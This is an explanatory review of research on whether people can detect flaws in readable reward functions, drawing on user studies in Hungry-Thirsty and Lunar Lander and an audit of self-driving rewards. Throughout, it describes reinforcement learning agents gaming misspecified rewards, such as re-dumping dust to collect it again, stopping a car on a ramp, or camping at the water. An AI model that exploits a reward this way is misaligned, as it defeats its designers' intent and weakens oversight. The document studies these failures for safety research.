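# Does a readable reward model help people find its flaws?

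## What a readable reward model is, and how to tell whether reading it helps

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent (the program in training) acts, a *reward function* gives a number to each step or outcome of its behaviour, and training adjusts the agent to increase the total. If the reward function gives high numbers to the wrong behaviour, more effective training produces more of that behaviour. Researchers have therefore proposed putting reward functions into forms that people can read, arguing that a reader could catch a mistake before anyone uses the function to train a system.

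The maker of a household vacuum robot might give it 1 point for every gram of dust it picks up, subtract 0.1 for each minute it runs and subtract 5 each time it hits the furniture. The step-by-step record of one evening's cleaning is a *trajectory*, and the sum of the rewards over a trajectory is its *return*. If the robot picks up 40 grams in 30 minutes and hits two chair legs, the return is 40 − 3 − 10 = 27. Many systems give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. The robot's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected return.

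The maker may have no idea what numbers to write. How many grams of dust is a scratched chair worth? A *reward model* is a reward function learned from data, usually from human judgements of which behaviour is better. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, use the standard recipe, which assumes that the probability of someone preferring trajectory *j* to trajectory *i* depends on their returns *R*:

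$$P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_j)}}{e^{R(\tau_i)} + e^{R(\tau_j)}}$$

If one option's reward is 2 points higher than another's, the reward model predicts that it will be preferred 88% of the time. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. This procedure doesn't favour models that people can understand, and it usually produces a neural network.

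### Readable forms

The simplest readable reward model is a list of weights. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) write the reward as R(s) = ωᵀΦ(s), where Φ(s) lists the features of a situation *s* and ω lists how much each one counts. For the vacuum robot, the features are grams, minutes and collisions, and the weights are 1, −0.1 and −5. In simple cases, the list can be just three or four numbers long.

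Code can hold the same weights and add conditions, such as a penalty that applies only when the battery is low and the robot is away from its dock. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the situation that leads to a number. Other designs output named sub-scores, such as cleanliness and safety, before adding them up. Some reward models for chatbots do this with qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or a language model applies to each case. It's probably the easiest of these to read, but also the one whose scores are hardest to predict, because they depend on who or what applies it.

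All of them become harder to read as they grow. A full decision tree of depth *d* contains 2^d − 1 questions. Kalra and Brown could explain a tree with three questions, which scored images of the digits 0 to 3. For the digits 0 to 9, they used a tree of depth four, with fifteen questions, and found it hard to work out exactly how it sorted the images. They had another problem on two Atari video games. Performance was best when the score was a weighted average over every end point of the tree, and nobody can trace that average back to a few yes-or-no answers.

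### What a reader has to do to see a flaw

A *flaw* is a feature of a reward function that makes it score behaviour differently from what its owners want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, uses a stricter definition, under which a reward is misspecified whenever it doesn't preserve the true objective's order of preference. Multiplying the vacuum robot's whole reward by ten changes the numbers on the page but doesn't make the reward misspecified, because the evenings stay in the same order.

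Less obvious rewrites are harmless too. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) builds on one called potential shaping, which assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each situation *s* and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from *s* to *s′*. Over a whole trajectory, the additions cancel except for a constant that depends only on where the agent started, which no policy can change. A sound reward can therefore look strange after shaping, and a reader who objects to the shaping raises a false alarm.

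Real flaws differ in how much work they require of the reader. A wrong weight requires the least. Suppose the maker types −0.05 for a collision instead of −5. Everything relevant is on the page, and the reader only has to judge whether a gram of dust should offset twenty collisions. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, call this misweighting. They built nine misspecified rewards for simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game, and trained agents on each. Four of the nine were misweighted, and only one of those four, which penalised lane changes too lightly, produced agents that did badly by the true standard. So a reader can correctly identify a wrong weight and still not know whether it will make agents perform badly.

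A missing attribute is harder to notice because it doesn't appear in the model. For example, the vacuum robot's reward has no term for noise at night. Kalra and Brown give a clearer example from CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart slides along a track with a pole balanced on top. The true rule gave 1 point per step while the pole stayed within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. The training data came from random play, where the pole usually falls long before the cart gets near the edge, so the preferences carried little information about position. The learned tree tested the pole's angle but had no clear boundary for the cart's position.

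Watching the agent would not have exposed this flaw, because agents trained on the tree scored 200 out of 200 from the usual starting point. Their average fell to about 8 only when Kalra and Brown started the cart at the edge of the permitted range, where agents trained on the true rule averaged 172. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, and they saw it in the tree without training an agent. But they were the only readers, and they already knew that the rule should include the cart's position.

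Other loopholes appear only when rewards add up over time. Suppose the vacuum robot can tip 10 grams of dust back onto the rug and pick them up again in two minutes. Each round earns 10 − 0.2 = 9.8 points, so an hour of this earns 294, against 27 for the evening of ordinary cleaning. The three weights all look reasonable, and checking them one at a time will not reveal the loophole. To find it, the reader has to imagine a sequence of actions that the maker never had in mind.

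*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a general form of the problem. If a reward function gives even a small reward for reaching an intermediate goal, the highest-scoring policy can be to stay there for ever. In one worked example, an intermediate reward one twentieth the size of the final reward is enough to cause this. A designer might naturally give a little credit for progress, and most readers would think it sensible.

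A reward based on an average can also contain a loophole that is hard to see. For a stretch of motorway where cars join from a ramp, Pan and colleagues rewarded high average speed instead of short commutes, which seems equivalent. Small policy networks let the car on the ramp merge. Larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the main road didn't have to slow down, which raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute. To find the loophole by reading the reward, a person would have had to anticipate the larger networks' strategy, and a trial run with a small network would not have revealed it.

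### The claim that reading helps oversight

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) made an early case for reading reward models. They argued that because reward learning often fails, people need ways to audit a learned reward and check that it does "truly capture user preferences". For example, a reward model learned from human drivers could end up favouring braking when a dashboard light is on, because the light comes on whenever a driver brakes. They also argued for reading the reward instead of the policy, because goals tend to be simpler than the means of reaching them, and they expected this difference to grow as agents became more capable. They borrowed an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a passenger on the way to the airport in a strange city cannot predict the driver's turns but can predict the arrival.

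Their evidence came from their own reading of networks they had trained to reproduce known rewards in small grid worlds and Atari games. They examined the networks using handmade inputs and saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the output. In one grid world, the agent was supposed to reach a goal block and cover it, but the network's rule was closer to "output 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere, otherwise 1". When the researchers deleted the block, the output was close to 1, as though the agent had reached it.

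This was good detective work, but it involved no participants, and the researchers could compare what they found with the environment's code, which an auditor of a real learned reward cannot do. The discovery was also a poor guide to behaviour. In a new grid with two goal blocks, the network's outputs were badly off, yet a policy trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. In their broader impact statement, the researchers warned that their methods "could give one a false sense of security", since they can expose problems but are not guaranteed to.

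Jenner and Gleave wanted to "spot potential deviations from the user's intention" before deployment. Their method searches among the shaped versions of a reward for the simplest, meaning the one with the fewest large values or the smoothest changes, and then draws a picture of it. They tested it on grid worlds and a simple driving task, using both hand-designed rewards and rewards learned from synthetic data. They judged the results themselves from heatmaps and plots, again without participants. The method made disguised rewards much easier to understand, but in the grid worlds, rewards learned from preferences stayed noisy and hard to understand.

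*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) aims to help people understand rewards "so that they can detect misalignments with their own values". Its explanations are pairs of short trajectories with the same starting point and different average rewards. For example, a car gets +4 for driving straight in one trajectory and +2 for swerving in the other, and the reader infers that swerving lowers the reward. In the experiment, a neural network, which the paper calls a proxy-human, took the place of the human reader. Wehner and colleagues trained it on 800 pairs, described by 46 hand-made features, and then had it predict the rewards of new trajectories. Its predictions correlated with the real rewards at 0.60 or below. They say this does not prove that the explanations are informative for humans, and they call for a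 user study. The network also only had to predict the reward, not judge whether it was a good one.

Wu (2025) also makes this claim in *Sailing by the Stars*, a review of reward models for language models, arguing that the models' opacity "hinders human trust and oversight" and that better interpretability would let people inspect and verify how a model reaches its scores. Wu reports no test with people. Wu also cautions that named sub-scores reveal only the qualities somebody chose in advance, and that the reasons newer models write for their scores need more study before anyone relies on them.

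None of these four works showed a flawed reward to someone who didn't already know what the flaw was. The claim could still be true, but the demonstrations show only that an expert who knows what to look for can see some flaws, not whether other people would see them.

### Understanding, simulating and detecting

Experiments on reward explanations with human participants tend to measure whether people understand or can simulate a reward, rather than whether they can detect its flaws. Someone *understands* the vacuum robot's reward if they know which features count and by how much. They can *simulate* it if they can work out that the evening described above scores 27. They *detect* a flaw if they realise that the reward ranks some evenings in the wrong order. A careful reader could manage the first two without error and never think of the trick with the dust, because detection also requires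 the reader's own idea of what the robot ought to do. Conversely, a cat owner may see at once that the list contains nothing about cats, but be unable to calculate the score.

Results can differ even between two measures of understanding. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah showed people simplified explanations of reward functions in two tasks, one about navigating a grid and one about collecting coloured samples. They separately measured how well people understood the reward's features and the corresponding policy. The amount of information an explanation lost was related to people's understanding of the features in both tasks, but to their understanding of the policy only in the grid task. The researchers suggest that the more complex pictures in the colour task may explain the difference. Both measures tested how well people had learned the reward they were given, so a participant who perfectly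 learned a bad reward would have got full marks.

People can help repair a reward without finding the fault. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) argues that a person who understands where a robot's reward has gaps will teach it more efficiently. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) partly supports this. Participants demonstrated a task by guiding a robot by hand, and explanations that narrowed down what they had to consider led to better recovery of a misaligned reward, though not to a lighter workload. The study did not score participants on whether they noticed anything wrong, so it is evidence more about teaching than about auditing.

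### Scoring an auditor

To score how well people detect errors, experimenters need to know which items contain them. They usually mix sound items with *planted errors*, which are faults they insert or select themselves. The scoring method comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to say yes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people looking for inaccurate or unfair outputs, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) extends it to monitoring AI systems in general.

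Suppose an auditor reads 20 reward functions, 10 sound and 10 flawed, and flags 8 of the flawed ones and 5 of the sound ones. The *detection rate* H, the share of flawed items flagged, is 80%. The *false alarm rate* FA, the share of sound items flagged, is 50%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual formulas for combining them:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(FA)\right]$$

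Here Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. It is unrelated to the features and potentials above. The auditor's sensitivity, d′ (read "d-prime"), is therefore 0.84 − 0 = 0.84. An auditor with a d′ of zero could not tell flawed from sound. The criterion *c* measures the auditor's leaning, and −0.42 means this auditor is inclined to flag.

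| Auditor | Flawed items flagged (of 10) | Sound items flagged (of 10) | Verdicts right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 5 | 65% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Lenient | 5 | 2 | 65% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.69 |
| Flags everything | 10 | 10 | 50% | 0 | −1.69 |

The suspicious and lenient auditors are equally good at telling flawed items from sound ones, but a study that reported only their detection rates, 80% and 50%, would make the suspicious one look better. The auditor who flags everything would have a perfect detection rate but no skill, and the one who approves everything is still right half the time. The formula for d′ fails for both of these auditors because Φ⁻¹ of 0 or 1 is infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to each count of flags and 1 to each total, so 0 out of 10 becomes 0.5 out of 11. The same correction would lower the suspicious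 auditor's d′ to 0.75.

With only ten flawed items, any figure of this kind is imprecise. A score of 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. An even split between sound and flawed items is also an experimental convenience that need not match practice. If only 10 reward functions in 200 were flawed, the suspicious auditor would still catch 8 of them but would also flag 95 sound ones, so only about one flag in thirteen would be correct. An auditor who approved everything would be right 95% of the time. How readily an auditor should flag reward functions depends on how common flaws are and on how much harm a missed flaw does compared with the effort wasted on a needless check.

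Confidence should be scored separately from accuracy, because a person who misses a flaw may still ask for help if they feel unsure, but will approve the reward model if they feel certain. *Overconfidence* is average stated confidence minus the share of answers that are right. If the suspicious auditor reports being 85% sure on average and is right 65% of the time, the overconfidence is 20 percentage points. This calculation works only when people state their confidence as a probability. If they use a seven-point scale instead, researchers can't subtract the share of right answers from the ratings, but they can still check whether people give higher ratings when they are right.

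The average can also hide the errors that matter most. The suspicious auditor approved seven functions, two of them flawed, so 71% of the approvals were right. The two flawed functions would go forward to training. If the auditor was 90% sure of the seven approvals, it was overconfident by 19 points on them.

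## Practitioners who write, choose and tune reward functions

The most direct evidence comes from three experiments whose participants knew reinforcement learning and could read the whole reward function. They wrote the function in one experiment, chose between two in another, and tuned a list of weights in the third. The researchers didn't ask them to flag flaws, so the experiments don't measure how often people notice flaws, but the researchers could check afterwards who had ended up with a bad reward function.

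### Writing four numbers

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, used a small problem called Hungry-Thirsty. The aim is to keep an agent fed for as many of 200 steps as possible on a 4 × 4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. On each step the agent can move one square, eat or drink. It can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty, and a meal keeps it fed for one step. Drinking at the water ends its thirst, but thirst returns with a probability of 10% on each later step. Walls block some moves, so the food and water are 3 steps apart in the easiest layout and 9 in the hardest.

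The reward function is four numbers, [a, b, c, d]. The agent gets *a* when it is hungry and thirsty, *b* when it is hungry but not thirsty, *c* when it is fed but thirsty, and *d* when it is neither. One correct answer, [0, 0, 1, 1], restates the aim by giving a point for every fed step, and it's hard to think of a more readable reward.

The 30 participants came from four US research universities: one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. All of them had done research on or with reinforcement learning, or had passed a course that covered it in depth. They had 55 minutes to choose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings, and they talked through their reasoning as they worked. Besides reading the reward function, they could train agents, watch them, plot how long they stayed fed and see where on the grid they spent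 their time. The designers of the ten best agents would each get a $10 bonus.

Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each final reward and checked whether it kept the agent fed as well as the best policy for the true aim did. In the easiest layout, 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) passed. In the hardest, only 14 (47%) passed, so the other 16 people (53%) had submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. With 30 participants, the true failure rate could be from about 36% to 70%. Grid size also mattered. The first 12 participants worked on a 6 × 6 grid, where only four of the rewards passed in the hardest layout, and Booth and colleagues shrank the grid after watching them struggle.

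Eleven people submitted a reward that worked in the easiest layout and failed in the hardest. The software moved the food and water each time a participant trained a new agent, so someone who trained only a few agents might never have seen the reward fail.

They also didn't need to take the risk, because every algorithm on offer could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1]. Still, 97% of participants added rewards or penalties to guide the agent's learning.

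### Adding up one participant's reward

Participant P23 submitted the reward function [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. It looks reasonable because the agent gets the least reward when it is both hungry and thirsty, the most when it is neither, and an amount in between when it is only one of these. The best policy under this reward is the right one in the easiest layout, but in the hardest layout the best policy is to stay at the water and go hungry.

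A simplified calculation, which ignores discounting and the 200-step limit, shows why by comparing two policies. An agent that *stays* keeps drinking at the water. An agent that *travels* walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty and walks back to drink, turning round early if it gets thirsty on the way. After a drink, the agent goes ten steps on average before it is thirsty again. The table gives the average number of steps in each condition between one bout of thirst and the next.

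| Condition | Reward per step | Stay at the water | Travel, 3 steps apart | Travel, 9 steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, thirsty | −0.05 | 1 | 2.98 | 6.74 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 | 10 | 3.44 | 6.51 |
| Fed, thirsty | 0.5 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1.0 | 0 | 6.56 | 3.49 |
| **Steps in the round** | | 11 | 13.71 | 17.13 |
| **Reward in the round** | | 4.95 | 8.50 | 6.60 |
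| **Average reward per step** | | **0.45** | **0.62** | **0.39** |

When the food is 3 steps away, travelling earns more than staying. When it is 9 steps away, staying earns more, so the agent never eats, although travelling would have kept it fed for about 45 of the 200 steps. (A rougher sum that gives the travelling agent nothing for the step on which it drinks puts travel at 0.58 and 0.36, and the conclusion is the same.)

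P23's four numbers are the same in both layouts. By this arithmetic, the best policy changes when the distance increases from six steps to seven, but the reward doesn't include distance. To see the problem, a reader has to ask how long the agent would spend in each condition under policies that nobody has written down.

A reader also could not memorise a safe value for *b*. If P23's other three numbers stay the same, *b* causes trouble above about 0.38 at 9 steps, but only above about 0.76 at 3 steps. Another participant, P25, chose a lower *b* of 0.3 and still failed with [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], largely because of *a*. At −1 a step, the penalties on the long thirsty walk back from the food outweigh the value of the meals.

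P23 described this kind of trap during the session. They said a positive *b* was a bad idea because the agent would "rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food", but they submitted a *b* of 0.5 anyway. So a person can correctly describe a flaw in general terms and still have it in their own four-number reward.

### Reading each number as a grade

Judging from the recordings, the mistakes seem to have come from how participants chose the numbers. Most (83%) ranked the conditions by how good they were. P25, for example, reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and should get a 1, being both was worst and should get a −1, and the others should fall in between. Only about 30% mentioned how rewards build up over time.

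Booth and colleagues call this approach myopic. It treats the reward as a set of grades, but the agent maximises a sum, which is why the vacuum robot tips out its dust. They note that Knox and Stone had earlier found similar short-sightedness among non-experts who trained agents by giving feedback, so it isn't limited to this puzzle or to people who know the theory.

An auditor could easily read a reward in the same way, by checking whether better conditions get higher numbers. They would then wrongly approve P23's reward and wrongly reject [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5], which gives a fed agent twice as much when it is thirsty as when it isn't. The second reward looks like a typing mistake, but it performed best in an earlier search by Singh, Lewis and Barto, on a version of the problem with no time limit.

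Practitioners don't seem to rely on reading the reward function in their ordinary work either. Booth and colleagues separately surveyed 24 people who had designed a reward function in the past year, 22 of whom had refined it by trial and error. To evaluate it, 18 watched the agent after training, 15 plotted some measure of its performance, and only two scored example trajectories. The survey didn't list rereading the function as an answer, and nobody added it under "other". Seven had caught their agent exploiting a loophole and changed the reward to close it.

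Trial and error can also lead people to choose a worse reward. In the experiment, 22 people tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layout. Fifteen of them had earlier tried a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard learning algorithms. For example, P20's own training runs led them to discard a reward that kept agents fed for about 28 steps per 200-step episode with one of these algorithms, and to submit one that kept them fed for about 0.2.

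### Choosing between two rewards

People may be bad at writing reward functions but better at judging them. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) came closer to testing this, again using the Hungry-Thirsty game. The participants were 11 practitioners who had all done reinforcement learning research. They read the rules, took a quiz on them and played the game. They then studied videos of 12 trajectories and a domain expert's ranking of them, and chose which of two reward functions better matched the expert's preferences.

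Each participant made four choices with only the two rewards to compare, four with an alignment score added, and four with the score and a chart. Participants could go back to the ranking and the videos throughout. A choice counted as right if agents trained on the chosen reward stayed fed longer than agents trained on the other. Muslimani and colleagues trained the agents with three algorithms and a range of settings, so that the answer would not depend on one lucky run.

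When participants had only the rewards to read, they chose correctly 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Six of the 11 did no better than guessing, although three got everything right. This condition had only about 44 choices, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 77%, and the range would be somewhat wider if it accounted for each person making several choices. Sensitivity was 0.54, using the usual formula for a choice between two options, d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(share right). The task was easier than an audit because participants knew that one of the two rewards was worse, whereas an auditor usually has only one reward and doesn't know whether it is flawed.

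In all 12 pairs, the worse reward had the higher *b*, so anyone who always picked the lower *b* would have scored 100%. In 11 of the pairs, agents trained on the worse reward stayed fed for fewer than two of the 200 steps on average, compared with roughly 30 to 52 steps for the better one. Most participants didn't find the pattern in *b*, even though they had read the rules, played the game and watched the videos.

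In the participants' defence, someone who correctly worked out the best policy under one of the wrong answers could have seen nothing wrong with it. That reward, [−0.05, 0.2, 1.0, 1.0], was the wrong answer in four pairs. By the same simplified arithmetic as before, travelling earns 0.28 a step under this reward even when the food is 9 steps away, while staying earns only 0.18. The best policy is therefore the right one, yet agents trained on this reward hardly ate, probably because they discovered the small, steady reward for drinking and never learned anything better. The study partly tested whether people could predict what agents would learn, which is harder than judging whether a reward sets the right priorities.

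### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The score that participants saw in the other two conditions is the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. To calculate it, a program takes pairs of trajectories that a person has compared, works out each trajectory's return under the reward function, and checks whether the higher return goes to the trajectory that the person prefers. The formula is

$$\sigma_{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

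where *P* is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, *Q* is the number on which they disagree, *X*₀ is the number tied only under the reward, and *Y*₀ is the number tied only in the person's judgement. The score runs from 1 for complete agreement to −1 for a complete reversal.

In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe car trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The four options make six pairs, and the reward orders five of them as such a person would and one the opposite way. There are no ties, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Researchers have done similar checks of preference order and accepted risk on published self-driving rewards.

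Each number in that reward looks sensible, and a reader could easily approve of a crash being five times as bad as a safe trip is good. When they compare driving with leaving the car parked, they have to state how much crash risk they would accept, and their disagreement with the reward follows from arithmetic.

The score also avoids the false alarms that harmless rewrites can cause. Muslimani and colleagues prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change its score, and neither does potential shaping, provided the trajectories being compared start from the same situation or the same mix of situations. The score can't reveal a loophole that none of the recorded trajectories contains. Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting trajectories that differ visibly in behaviour. In Hungry-Thirsty, scores based on 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores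 based on 1,200, but the researchers already knew what good and bad behaviour looked like in that test.

Participants chose correctly 93% of the time when they saw the score, and 95% when they also saw the chart. Most said the score helped them understand the rewards, but their accuracy doesn't establish that. Muslimani and colleagues generated the "expert" ranking from the number of steps the agent stayed fed, calculated the score from that ranking, and used the same step count to decide which choices were right. The score therefore partly revealed the right answer, and a participant could do very well by picking the higher number without reading either reward.

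The comparison still suggests that reading was difficult because it required adding up rewards over hundreds of steps, which a computer does easily. Without the score, participants had the same expert ranking and the same videos, so they could in principle have worked out the returns themselves. One participant said that everything needed for the decision was there, but that going through the trajectories on paper would be very hard and slow. Another wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Six people spent longer on the choices without the score and still got more of them wrong.

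The evidence on confidence is weak. Participants rated their confidence after each set of four choices, not after each choice, so the ratings can't show whether they felt surer when they were right. The written results give no figures for confidence, but they do report that the overall workload rating fell from 3.19 to 1.96 out of 7 when the score was available. So the task felt easier, but it is unclear whether the six people who did no better than guessing knew that they were guessing.

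### Tuning eight weights

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners set the weights of a reward function from scratch. The task was Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. The reward had eight features: changes in distance to the landing pad, speed, tilt and leg contact, use of the side and main engines, crashes and safe landings. Participants received a description of each feature and pseudocode for calculating it.

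This time the domain expert was a real person, one of the researchers, who compared 148 pairs of videos without seeing any rewards or other measurements. Participants watched 15 of the pairs. Whenever they changed the weights, all 11 could see the resulting returns for the trajectories in the videos, and six also saw the alignment score. They could revise as often as they liked and averaged more than 40 revisions. Muslimani and colleagues trained agents only after participants had finished, testing each person's final reward with 125 landing attempts.

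Agents landed on the pad 63% of the time with rewards from the group that saw the score, and 20% with rewards from the group that didn't. Seeing the score gave away much less of the answer here, because the outcome was landing rather than agreement with the expert. But the 20% comes entirely from one person, whose agents landed 99% of the time. The other four people in that group produced agents that never landed on the pad. The reported p-value of 0.042 is for a one-sided test, which checks only whether the score helped. A two-sided test on the same results gives about 0.08.

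The individual rewards say more about reading than the averages do. These two came from different groups:

| | Participant without the score | Participant with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Change in distance to the pad | −1 | −1 |
| Change in speed | 0 | 0.1 |
| Change in tilt | −1 | −0.1 |
| Change in leg contact | 1 | 1 |
| Side engine | −0.1 | 0 |
| Main engine | −0.1 | 0 |
| Crash | −10 | −10 |
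| Safe landing | 10 | 10 |
| **Alignment score** | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| **Landed on the pad** | 0% | 100% |

An auditor who had to approve one of these rewards might well choose the left-hand one, because all its weights have the right sign and it discourages wasted fuel. The right-hand reward even gives the lander a small bonus for speeding up. The engine penalties may explain the difference in results, since running the main engine for 200 steps would lose 20 points, twice the bonus for landing safely. Muslimani and colleagues did not test this, and the agents may have failed for another reason related to training. Either way, it is very hard to tell from the weights which reward will teach the lander to land.

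The score would also have misled the auditor, since the reward that failed had the higher one. Across both groups, four people finished with scores between 0.61 and 0.68. Two of them had agents that landed at least 99% of the time, and the other two had agents that never landed, so scores in the middle of the range were a poor guide to whether the spacecraft would land. A high score was a good sign, since the agents with the three highest scores, from 0.75 to 0.81, landed 60%, 100% and 99% of the time.

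Other flaws were visible in the weights themselves. The distance feature measures how much farther from the pad the lander has moved, so its weight should be negative. Two people submitted a positive weight, which rewards flying away, and a third gave 20 points for crashing. None of their agents ever landed on the pad. A wrong sign should be the easiest flaw to catch by reading, yet all three submitted one despite having the feature descriptions and revising their weights 16, 54 and 79 times. The reward for crashing may have been deliberate, because the expert preferred a quick crash to a long hover that ended in a crash anyway. If so, that participant matched a preference in the videos but neglected the landing. One of the two people who rewarded flying away had the alignment score, which was a mediocre 0.42 when they stopped.

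Muslimani and colleagues also had a program fit the eight weights directly to the expert's 148 comparisons, using a version of the score that an algorithm can optimise. Its rewards produced landings 70% of the time, about as often as the rewards from people who tuned by hand with the score. The simulation's own default weights produced landings every time, so the eight features were good enough and the hard part was finding the weights.

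### From designing rewards to auditing them

People may still be able to audit readable rewards, because writing a reward is a different job from checking one. Many participants in Booth and colleagues' study added a reward for quenching thirst because they thought it would help the agent learn, but an auditor would have no reason to want it there. An outsider may also notice things that the author has stopped seeing, and someone who couldn't write a good reward might still recognise a bad one.

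The choice experiment weakens this defence, because those participants hadn't written the rewards and still got only 65% right. The conditions were also easier than an auditor could normally expect. The rewards in Hungry-Thirsty had four numbers, the aim fitted into one sentence, and all the participants knew the theory. A reward model for a chatbot or a self-driving car has far more parts, and people disagree about what it should favour. But the sample was only 11 people, and three of them made no mistakes when judging from the rewards alone. Some people may be good at this, and an organisation could try to find them.

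In all three experiments, everyone could read the reward, so the results can't show how much worse people would have done with an opaque one. The choice experiment lacked a group that saw the alignment score, the ranking and the videos, but not the four numbers. Comparing that group's accuracy with the 93% in the experiment would show how much reading the reward helped once people had the score. In Lunar Lander, an experimenter could similarly hide the weights of finished rewards from half the participants, show everyone the returns, and ask which rewards are safe to train on.

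## Checking the published reward functions of self-driving research

Hungry-Thirsty and Lunar Lander are toy problems, and people might take more care over a reward function meant for a car. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021; journal version 2023), Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined reward functions from published research. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving, including every one they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues and some from specialist driving venues. They arbitrarily picked ten for close study and wrote to their authors to fill in missing details.

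The reward functions were readable, and most were short sums of terms such as speed, lane position and collisions. Nearly all were flawed, and the worst flaws were found without training an agent.

### Eight checks

The audit used eight sanity checks. Knox and colleagues treat a failure on any of the first four as proof of a problem, and a failure on any of the last four as a reason to look more closely.

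| Check | Sign of trouble | Result or example |
|---|---|---|
| *Failure proves a flaw* | | |
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, not for an outcome | 13 of 19 papers |
| 2. Preference order | The reward ranks two trajectories the opposite way from almost everyone | 7 of 9 rewards |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people would | 9 of 9 rewards |
| 4. Learnable loophole | Trained agents misbehave because the reward pays them to | One mild case |
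| *Failure is a warning* | | |
| 5. Missing attribute | Something people care about is absent | Example: passenger comfort |
| 6. Redundant attribute | Two terms count the same outcome | Example: a collision penalty plus repair costs |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Designers adjusted the reward until agents behaved | All 8 teams that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem | 9 of 10 papers |

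The shaping check is less decisive than its place in the table suggests, because the auditors admit that deciding what counts as shaping is subjective, and a small enough bonus for good habits might do no harm. Still, potential shaping, described earlier, cannot change which policy is best, whereas the reward functions in these papers favour habits such as staying near the lane's centre, overtaking or steering straight without that guarantee. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

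The loophole check requires a trained agent. The only loophole it found was a reward that led a racing car to keep to the middle of the track when a faster line was available. The auditors suspect that trial and error had already removed the blatant loopholes. The second and third checks still exposed flaws that trial and error had not removed.

### A crash compared with a parked car

To check preference order, an auditor picks two trajectories that almost everyone would rank the same way, calculates the return of each, and checks whether the preferred one has the higher return. Knox and colleagues compared a trajectory in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway with one in which it never leaves its parking space.

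One of the ten reward functions came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage, which runs from 0 to 1, and 2 times the share of the car that is on the pavement or in the wrong lane. Knox and colleagues assumed a 1 km route, a speed of 60 km/h and a crash in the wrong lane that wrecks the car. The return for the crash is then

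$$500 + (0.05 \times 60) - 0.00002 - 2 \approx 501$$

The parked car gets a reward of 0, which is lower than the reward for the crash. Wrecking the car reduces the reward by as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress.

Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison scored the crash higher. (In the tenth paper's task, a collision appeared to be impossible.) One of the seven was for a racing game, so a fairer count is six of eight.

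The weight on damage in CARLA's reward looks suspiciously small, but other failures are harder to spot. A reward function by Liang and colleagues subtracts 100 points when the car hits a vehicle or a pedestrian, and adds the car's speed in km/h. At 60 km/h, the penalty looks larger than the reward. But the car receives the speed reward ten times a second, so it makes up the penalty for hitting a pedestrian in a sixth of a second. Readers will miss this if they don't know how long a time step lasts, or if they look at one moment at a time, as Muslimani and colleagues saw practitioners do.

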